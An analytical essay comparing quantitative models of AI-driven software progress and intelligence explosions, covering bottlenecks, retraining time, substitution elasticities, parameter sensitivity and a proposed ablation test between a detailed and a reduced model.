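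1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105 percent by default, so AI reaches 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute.
2. Human and AI coders together supply coding labour, with a σ of 1/3 between tasks. Coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so four times the coding labour gives only about twice the speed.
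3. Coding labour combines with computing power for experiments, with a σ of about 0.87. More of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but not without limit.
4. Research taste multiplies the result to give total research effort.
5. Research effort improves the software according to the growth equation. Multiplying software efficiency by the computing power for training gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

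In the original version, a typical researcher at the company has a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the second researcher's choices produce 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste they surpass.

The same equations apply in all three stages, but different parts of them matter in each. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, ending with an "Automated Coder" that could replace the company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which makes all human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of computing power.

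Coding matters less as these stages go on, because even unlimited coding labour has to share a limited number of chips for experiments. Taste has no such bottleneck in the model, since better choices get more out of each experiment. Suppose AI's taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With the chips fixed and no further gains from coding, research effort is proportional to S^m, and the growth equation becomes

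growth rate of S = c · S^(m−β)

This is the earlier equation with m in place of λ. If m is greater than β, taste alone can produce a software intelligence explosion, at least until AI nears the limits of intelligence. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves, which is hard to measure.

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The December 2025 version made this estimate by extrapolating METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced new data and parameter values. A larger revision in mid-2026 added two alternatives to the time horizon: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue the leading AI company earns.

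The mid-2026 revision also added the time it takes to train a new AI system. In earlier versions, a software improvement raised the AI's abilities immediately. In reality, the company first has to train a system that uses the improvement, which lengthens each round of the loop (the generation time). According to the AI Futures Project, this change made very fast progress less likely.

The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats the growth of computing power as an input and leaves out hardware research and the wider economy. It has no separate limit on training data, which the paper assumes will improve in step with algorithms. Only some of the model's parameter values are based on data, and the paper describes the others as "intuitive guesses".

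### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a version that was easier to understand and less dependent on time horizon. In the AI Futures Model, he found, one parameter for how time horizon grows could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model drops time horizon and research taste, and treats all research work as one set of tasks. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

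f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is physical computing power, and C · S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and computing power, and v sets how fast automation spreads as AI improves.

The first equation adds Amdahl's law to the growth equation. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks limit the speed of research because AI does the others too quickly to cause delays. If f, the fraction of tasks AI can do, is 0.9, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention as before.

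The second equation is an S-shaped curve in which automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so some work is always left for people.

| Quantity | Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | Sets the starting pace |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | AI makes research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times the effective compute |
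| α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Labour matters less than computing power |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Doubling both inputs raises research output 1.7- to 2-fold |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | Each doubling of S cuts its growth rate by 19% to 50%, if research output stays the same |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Hiring slows down |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 | Chip supply keeps growing, but more slowly |

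Kwa draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall to zero at the ends of the range. METR describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses" from other models and asking around. Within the range for v alone, going from 50 to 99 percent automation could take about 1,000 times the effective compute (if 1/v is 1.5) or about 240 million times (if 1/v is 4.2).

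Kwa deliberately makes three choices that slow progress: a σ of zero between tasks, no full automation and no built-in acceleration in capabilities. A fourth choice makes progress faster. He combines labour and computing power with a σ of 1, so unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of people. He argues that this matters little because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he studies.

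The two equations also show whether software can accelerate on its own in this model. The second can be rearranged as

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C · S / E)^v

Once C · S is much larger than E, the right-hand side grows in proportion to S^v. Putting this into the first equation, with people and chips held fixed, gives

growth rate of S = c · S^(αv−β)

An explosion therefore requires αv to be greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v is at most 1/1.5, so αv is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. No run with these ranges will produce a software intelligence explosion. This follows from the ranges Kwa assumed and is not evidence that an explosion is impossible. Kwa intended the model for estimating when AI will automate research, and he warns that later progress could be faster than it predicts if AI develops superhuman research taste.

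AI progress can still speed up in the model because more chips and researchers arrive from outside. The model's median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032.

### Which mechanisms each model contains

The table shows the AI Futures Model as it stood after its mid-2026 revision.

| Mechanism | GATE | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does research | No, progress depends on spending | Yes | Yes |
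| Research taste separate from coding | No | Yes | No |
| Computing power as a limit on experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| σ between tasks | 0.61, for the whole economy | 0.33, for coding | 0 |
| Full automation possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to train each new system | No, training is continuous | Yes | No |
| Growth of computing power | The planner chooses it | Set in advance | Set in advance |
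| Rising cost of rapid chip expansion | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware research | Yes | No | No |
| Wider economy | Yes | No | No |
| Ceiling on software progress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate limit on training data | No | No | No |

The best reference model depends on the question, and it isn't always the one with the most mechanisms. GATE is the broadest of the three, but it lacks the feedback loop in which AI does AI research, which even Kwa's two equations include. GATE is more useful for studying how chip shortages affect economic growth. The AI Futures Model is more useful for estimating the chance of a software intelligence explosion, because it includes the feedback loop that could cause one.

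None of the three models has a separate limit on training data, so comparing them on matched inputs couldn't show whether a shortage of data would hold back AI progress.

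## Which omitted mechanisms decide whether an AI growth model predicts an explosion?

Simple growth models often leave out the time each round of improvement takes, the difference between what AI can do and how cheaply it does it, and the computing power that experiments need. Each omission can make progress look more explosive than it would be. How much it matters depends on what the forecaster means by an explosion, because people use the word for at least three outcomes:

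- AI capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.
- Progress keeps accelerating while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.
- Progress passes a finite threshold by a deadline. For example, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 percent. For more than ten years of progress, they put it at about 20 percent.

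In the basic growth equation, lasting acceleration always ends in a singularity, since both require returns to research (r) above 1. Restoring a missing mechanism can allow lasting acceleration without a singularity.

### The time each round takes

The basic equation is continuous, so it leaves out the generation time (the length of each round). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) shows that including the generation time rules out a singularity unless that time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

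Suppose AI capability A starts at 1 and grows at the rate dA/dt = A². The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at time 1. Now suppose improvements take effect only in rounds of length 0.1, each of which adds 0.1 × A². After one round A is 1.1, and after two it is 1.221. A is only about 6 at time 1, and about 16,250 at time 1.5. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

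| Threshold for A | Continuous model passes it at | Model with rounds of 0.1 passes it at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1.6 |
| Infinity | 1 | Never |

The omission therefore determines whether a singularity occurs, but only affects when A crosses a finite threshold. A delay can still greatly change a tail probability if the deadline is close. Suppose the growth rate is k × A², and k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2. The probability that A passes a million by time 1 is 67 percent in the continuous model and zero in the model with rounds. By time 2 the probabilities are 100 and 86 percent, and by time 3 both are 100 percent.

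In Ord's general result, a singularity requires that the lengths of all the rounds sum to a finite total and that A grows without limit. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, speed doubles monthly after the fifth doubling, and a million-fold improvement takes 5.1 years instead of just under four.

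Whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast progress is in the meantime. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on units of time, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. This process has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, at about time 2. In another example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster and each adds less to A than the one before. This process has a singularity at about time 101, but A is only just over 400 at time 99.

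Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. A successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades to design, and better pretraining takes months. AI can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up while generations get shorter, continues at a fast exponential rate once they reach the minimum, and levels off near a ceiling. This would not make progress safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

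Tom Davidson had already considered retraining, the main source of delay, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that it slows an explosion without preventing it. On his central estimate, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time must also halve. Developers can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, which lets them train an equally good system in half the time, so the pace doubles about every six doublings instead of five. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

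Retraining costs more time if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Davidson's spreadsheet model gives these times from full automation to a singularity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
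| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

All three cases finish within a year if retraining is left out, but only the fastest does if retraining is included and the first run takes 100 days. A one-year forecast therefore has to include retraining, though a five-year forecast can perhaps omit it.

The spreadsheet still reaches a singularity because it lets training time shrink without limit, which Davidson does not expect in reality. The effect of a minimum training time depends on how soon training reaches it. On his central estimate, training time halves with every six doublings of software. If training takes three months now and can never take less than one, it reaches the minimum once software has improved 729-fold (3⁶). Reaching a one-week minimum would take an improvement of roughly 5 million-fold. GATE's default ceiling is 10,000, so the one-week minimum would make no difference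 in a model with that ceiling.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson and his earlier co-author Daniel Eth, say they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training could hold back progress. Training runs can take three months or more, but developers can also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, and nobody knows how much progress they can make that way.

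### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the usual single measure of AI with two. Capability, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If an AI system starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency.

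If a growth model represents research effort as a single number, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His formula shows how much the two kinds of progress depend on each other. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, as in GATE. The last column gives research output as the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount.

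| Situation | Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AI becomes 1,000 times as efficient | 50% | 1,000,000 | 5,800 |
| AI becomes more capable | 99.9% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Output soon stops rising if only efficiency improves, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Improving only capability doesn't raise output here, because AI spreads the same amount of labour over more tasks. A model that added human and AI labour together would give an output of about a million in the second row, more than 170 times too high.

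An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η as technology (A) improves, and the share of tasks left for people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With λ and β as in the basic growth equation, the conditions are

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The lower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is close to 1, because the tasks still done by humans then limit the other tasks less.

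Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour. In logarithmic terms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research labour by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the ratio is 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He then draws all the inputs at random 200,000 times.

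| Quantity | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in the 49 percent of draws where both conditions hold. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth produce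 one.

The same figures work as an ablation test. Dropping the capability condition raises the share of explosions from 49 to 56 percent, while dropping the efficiency condition raises it to 85 percent. With these inputs, a one-number model is a fair substitute if its number measures efficiency, but not if it measures only which tasks AI can do.

Many of the simulated explosions would be slow. With returns of 1.07, a tenfold increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 17 percent. A draw with returns of 0.99 would look much the same for a long time, yet Tadepalli counts it as no explosion. His conditions describe long-run behavior, so they don't give the probability of ten years' progress in one year.

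The result is also sensitive to how he measures the inputs, because so many draws lie close to 1. His figure for efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Used alone, the highest estimate, which comes from the falling price of running AI models, would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the lowest would give 0.10. The estimate of capability returns also rests on little data, since only 15 of METR's tasks with measured lengths take people longer than four hours. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite once AI is perfectly reliable on the kind of task tested, even if it still lacks other skills.

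Tadepalli acknowledges several omissions. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, and AI never does every task in it. If AI develops better research taste than any human, the model treats this as an ordinary efficiency gain. The model also leaves out generation time, so acceleration in it always leads to a singularity.

Davidson and Eth start from the point at which AI can do all the research, so they can skip the capability condition and need only r above 1. Chan and colleagues take the same approach, using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The simple model may be good enough for estimating what follows full automation, but it can't give the chance of an explosion before then, because that depends on how quickly AI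 takes over the remaining human tasks.

Efficiency may be too broad a quantity. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve only some of the algorithms that training requires. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI eliminates the computing power that one of them needs, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also note that AI progress could accelerate on easily checked work, including some AI research, without accelerating on the broader skills that the economy needs. A model that measures AI progress with a single number could not represent either possibility.

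### Experiments that need computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace the computing power that experiments need. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies use more computing power per employee, and σ is the percentage increase for each 1% rise in the relative price of labour. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so they appear to be strong substitutes.

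They then assume instead that the input that matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than raw computing power. If the largest training run grows tenfold, such an experiment needs ten times as much computing power. This changes the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The result reverses because, although chips became much cheaper, training runs grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher.

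Whitfill and Wu also derive what each value of σ implies once AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed:

| σ between labour and computing power (or experiments) | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research input is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Improvements get easier to find as software improves |

If r is 1.25 and σ is 1, labour's share must be above 80 percent for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for σ below 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. The choice between counting chips and counting experiments therefore determines whether their model allows an explosion.

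They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar. However, 0.89 is the only estimate in its column below 1, and by their own theory a σ that low would block an explosion. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

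The data are weak on research computing power, which matters most to the argument. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second column depends only on how staff numbers changed with pay, chip prices and the size of training runs. The ratio is also doubtful. The later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than final training runs implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, although the two figures may define research differently.

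In later work, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI might help them extrapolate better.

In Tadepalli's estimate, counting computing power for experiments as a research input raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, the top of his range. This lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. If input growth were fixed at 1.15, about 29 percent of draws from his distribution for efficiency progress would meet the efficiency condition, instead of 56 percent.

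Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) makes the fullest case against a bottleneck. Estimates from the wider economy put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at about 0.45 to 0.87. Applied to AI research, they imply that unlimited AI labour could make progress at most 2 to 100 times as fast. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. He also notes that the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they reflect the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. His best guess for σ in AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

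This table shows how many times faster software progress becomes under the standard formula for combining two inputs, with computing power fixed and both inputs equally important at the start. A σ of 0.71 is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that sceptics have used.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
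| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson concludes that a bottleneck probably won't matter until the late stages of an explosion. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, where leaving out the bottleneck changes little. But for a 1,000-fold increase, a model without the bottleneck overstates the speed by a factor of three with σ at 0.83, and by a factor of more than six with σ at 0.71. An increase of that size could come early in an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs, whereas such companies employ thousands.

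Davidson also disputes that near-frontier experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit if experiments were the scarce input in those years. If researchers were scarcer, algorithms could have kept improving despite such a limit, which would appear only once AI made labour abundant.

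He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite bottlenecks, where an explosion means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly predicts that limits on training data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are of any use. Tadepalli cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, in which all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

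capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes capability ten times as high, and raising it further does nothing until T grows. An explosion on fixed hardware would then stop at a ceiling that the usual formula, A × T, doesn't contain. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they expected to have more chips, and might find others if chips stopped getting more plentiful.

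Forecasters can partly avoid choosing between these formulas by measuring how much each improvement in AI raises research output, since that measurement includes the effect of any current bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues try this roughly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research output by 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with a model that scored roughly 16 points higher than the one available when coding agents appeared. That is about 9 percent per point, and probably an overestimate, since it relies on the engineers' own judgement and covers only the human part of the work. A shortage of chips for experiments could later reduce the gain per point, so forecasters can't use a figure from 2026 to determine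 which formula is right.

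## Do reduced AI growth models reproduce the detailed ones?

Nobody seems to have run a reduced AI growth model and a detailed one on the same inputs and compared the results case by case. The closest comparison is between the 33-parameter AI Futures Model and the eight-parameter model that Kwa built as a simpler version of it. On their central settings, both models project that AI will do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s.

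They differ on what could happen after that. The December 2025 version of the larger model, with parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gives a 38 percent chance that improving research taste is enough to cause a software intelligence explosion. In Kwa's model, the chance of an explosion is zero.

### Kwa's results

Kwa's note for METR gives the median date for 99 percent automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Most of the 40 sampled runs he plots reach that level in the early to mid-2030s. In most of his simulations, by 2035 software has become 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient and research output has grown 300- to 3,000-fold.

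For his sensitivity analysis, he fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others from their distributions and recorded the median date. Only two parameters moved it much. One is β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delayed the median to 2034. The other is 1/v, the slowness of automation. The median reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. At 3.6, AI needs about 37 times as much effective compute to go from 50 to 73 percent automation.

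Kwa concludes that the larger model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications". He also thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

He criticises one parameter in the larger model because it can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. A simplified calculation shows why its effect is so large. If AI can now do coding tasks that take people four hours, and full automation requires tasks that take 125 years of work (roughly the larger model's assumption), the time horizon must double about 16 times. If every doubling takes five months, the total is 6.7 years. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total is 3.4 years.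 If each later one takes 10 percent more, the total is 15 years.

One commenter on Kwa's note replied that this sensitivity may not be a fault, because a wide range of dates is the correct result if nobody knows whether the doublings will get easier. Kwa answered that time horizon is a poor way to find out, and that researchers should measure directly how much AI speeds up research. A developer of the larger model doubted that such measurements were much more precise at the time, though both agreed that they might be by the end of 2026.

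Until those measurements exist, dropping time horizon mostly moves the uncertainty to v. Kwa's model still requires a value for v, and his range is an educated guess.

### Why the dates agree

A single run of Kwa's equations, with every uncertain input at the middle of its range, reaches 99 percent automation around the start of 2033. By the start of 2035, research output has grown about 600-fold. Growth in the chip supply accounts for a factor of about 110, automation for a factor of 3 and hiring for a factor of 1.8. The date therefore depends mostly on chips, whose growth Kwa sets in advance.

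Another commenter found the same thing by changing the model. With software progress removed, the model still reached 99 percent automation by 2045. Letting a shortage of labour or computing power hold back research delayed the date by perhaps two years, even when the scarcer of the two set the pace. The commenter had expected this assumption to be crucial.

These are useful ablation tests of the median date, but they provide little evidence about a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with a fixed chip supply.

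The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the two models were independent. Kwa's assumed growth in computing power after 2030 approximates the larger model's, and he took many of his other ranges partly from existing forecasting models. The milestones also differ, because the larger model's Automated Coder can do all coding but not all research, while Kwa's 99 percent refers to research as a whole.

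Kwa also changed several mechanisms at once, and the seven differences he lists from the larger model don't all push the date the same way. The two models could therefore give similar dates because errors cancel, as happened in one of the climate comparisons.

The larger model's history suggests that structure can matter. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's previous models did. Much of the change came from assuming a smaller speed-up before AI can do all the coding.

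Kwa still had good reasons for his choices. He wanted to know whether AI would automate research soon even without full automation, superhuman research taste or any substitution between tasks. Leaving out mechanisms that can only speed up progress gives a cautious estimate, so an early date in his model suggests that the larger model's early dates don't depend on those mechanisms. This argument holds if his assumptions about chips and the automation curve are right.

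One of the larger model's authors thought the results gave an implausibly high probability that 99 percent automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. He argued against widening the ranges just to match that view, because the mismatch probably comes from factors the model leaves out.

The same author pointed out that one of Kwa's simplifications depends on another. Kwa defends his formula for combining labour and computing power by arguing that their ratio changes only 10- to 100-fold. In the larger model the ratio can change much more, because AI eventually does all the coding. So the formula is a reasonable approximation in a model without full automation, but may not be in one that includes it.

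### Changing one mechanism on matched inputs

Comparing the bottleneck rules is cleaner because it isolates one difference between the models, the value of σ. The maximum speed-up in research labour is 1/(1 − f) with Kwa's σ of zero, and 1/(1 − f)^1.5 with the σ of 1/3 that the larger model uses for coding.

The two rules give speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.7 with 30 percent of tasks automated, but 100 and 1,000 with 99 percent automated. Kwa guesses that AI currently makes research labour 1.4 to 2.5 times as productive, which fits either rule, so a test on today's AI systems could easily fail to distinguish them.

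That tenfold gap has a smaller effect on software progress, because labour is only one input to research. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, ten times the labour makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Most of the gap also appears late. Replacing σ = 0 with σ = 1/3 in the run described above, while keeping the same pace of progress in January 2026, makes 99 percent automation arrive only about four months earlier.

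The effect on explosions is much larger. When AI does nearly all the research on fixed hardware, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, where S is software efficiency. Raising this to the power 1.5, and then to labour's exponent α, gives

growth rate of S = c · S^(1.5αv − β)

With σ = 0, an explosion requires αv > β, which Kwa's ranges rule out. With σ = 1/3, it requires 1.5αv > β, and the left side can reach 0.35, which is above the lowest β of 0.3. This one change of mechanism therefore makes an explosion possible, while moving the median date by a few months.

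How much an input matters also depends on whether the model is used to estimate the date or to determine if an explosion occurs. Labour's share of research input, α, barely affected the date in Kwa's sensitivity analysis, but in the condition for an explosion, a 10 percent change in α has the same effect as a 10 percent change in v.

### Bounded and independent inputs

An explosion is still possible, but only in a small corner of Kwa's parameter space, where α and v are near their maximum and β is near its minimum. Its probability depends on how the analyst samples the inputs. Kwa's independent triangular distributions make values near the ends of a range rare. The table gives the probability of an explosion with σ = 1/3, assuming each distribution peaks in the middle of its range.

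| Distribution of each input | Inputs independent | Inputs perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 500 |
| Every value equally likely | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 32 |

"Perfectly linked" means that all the inputs are always equally near the ends of their ranges that favour an explosion. That is an extreme assumption, but complete independence is doubtful too. For example, if AI research has many easy improvements left, it may also be easier than expected to automate. All four cells use the same ranges, so the difference between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 32 comes entirely from assumptions about the shape of the distributions and the dependence between inputs, for which Kwa had little data.

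The ends of the ranges matter just as much. Kwa mentions that another researcher, David Rein, would raise the lower end of the range for 1/v from 1.5 to 2.1 and keep the upper end at 4.2. With Rein's range, 1.5αv can't exceed 0.25, so an explosion becomes impossible again in every cell. If β could be as low as 0.2 instead of 0.3, an explosion would be possible even with σ = 0. GATE's default for the same exponent is 0.32, close to the bottom of Kwa's range.

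A small sample can also miss extreme outcomes. An outcome that appears in none of 40 random runs could still have a true probability as high as about 7 percent. Kwa also stops his plotted runs at 99.9999 percent automation to keep the calculation stable, so the plots leave out the part of the path where bottlenecks have almost disappeared.

### A test that someone could run

A direct test would use the AI Futures Model as the detailed model and measure how much Kwa's simplifications change one tail probability. GATE would be a poor choice of detailed model because it doesn't include AI doing AI research.

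1. **Fix the question.** The threshold should be a quantity that both models calculate. An example is software efficiency growing at least 125-fold within 12 months at some point before 2040. That would be three years of progress in one, at the fivefold yearly pace that Kwa assumes for January 2026.

2. **Fix the version.** The reference keeps changing. Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project had moved towards shorter timelines, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moving forward from late 2029. The mid-2026 revision then changed the model's structure as well.

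3. **Match the inputs.** Both models should use the same draws for β, the growth of computing power and the current pace of progress. The automation curves need a translation, because the larger model's curve covers only coding. Where Kwa's model lacks an input, such as research taste, the analyst can hold it fixed at a value that reproduces the larger model's typical run.

4. **Remove mechanisms one at a time.** Kwa's list of seven differences is a ready-made plan. The analyst would set σ to zero in the larger model, restore it, then cap automation just below 100 percent, and so on. The model's website already has switches for turning some features off. The final version should make all seven changes together.

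5. **Compare cases near the threshold.** The analyst runs both models on each draw and counts the misses and false alarms. Extra draws should come from the region where the larger model's growth falls just short of 125-fold or just exceeds it.

6. **Correct the estimate.** The larger model's result replaces the smaller one's for every draw near the threshold. A further random sample from the remaining draws would check for misses elsewhere.

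7. **Widen the inputs.** The analyst repeats the comparison with longer tails and plausible links between the inputs. If the two models agree only while β stays above 0.3, the agreement says little about a world in which β is lower.

The computation would be modest. The AI Futures Model's website takes roughly a second to recalculate a scenario. At that speed, it would take about 25 hours on one processor to run nine versions 10,000 times each: the full model, seven versions that each lack a different mechanism, and one that lacks all seven. Testing all 128 combinations of mechanisms would take about 15 days, or less than four hours on 100 processors.

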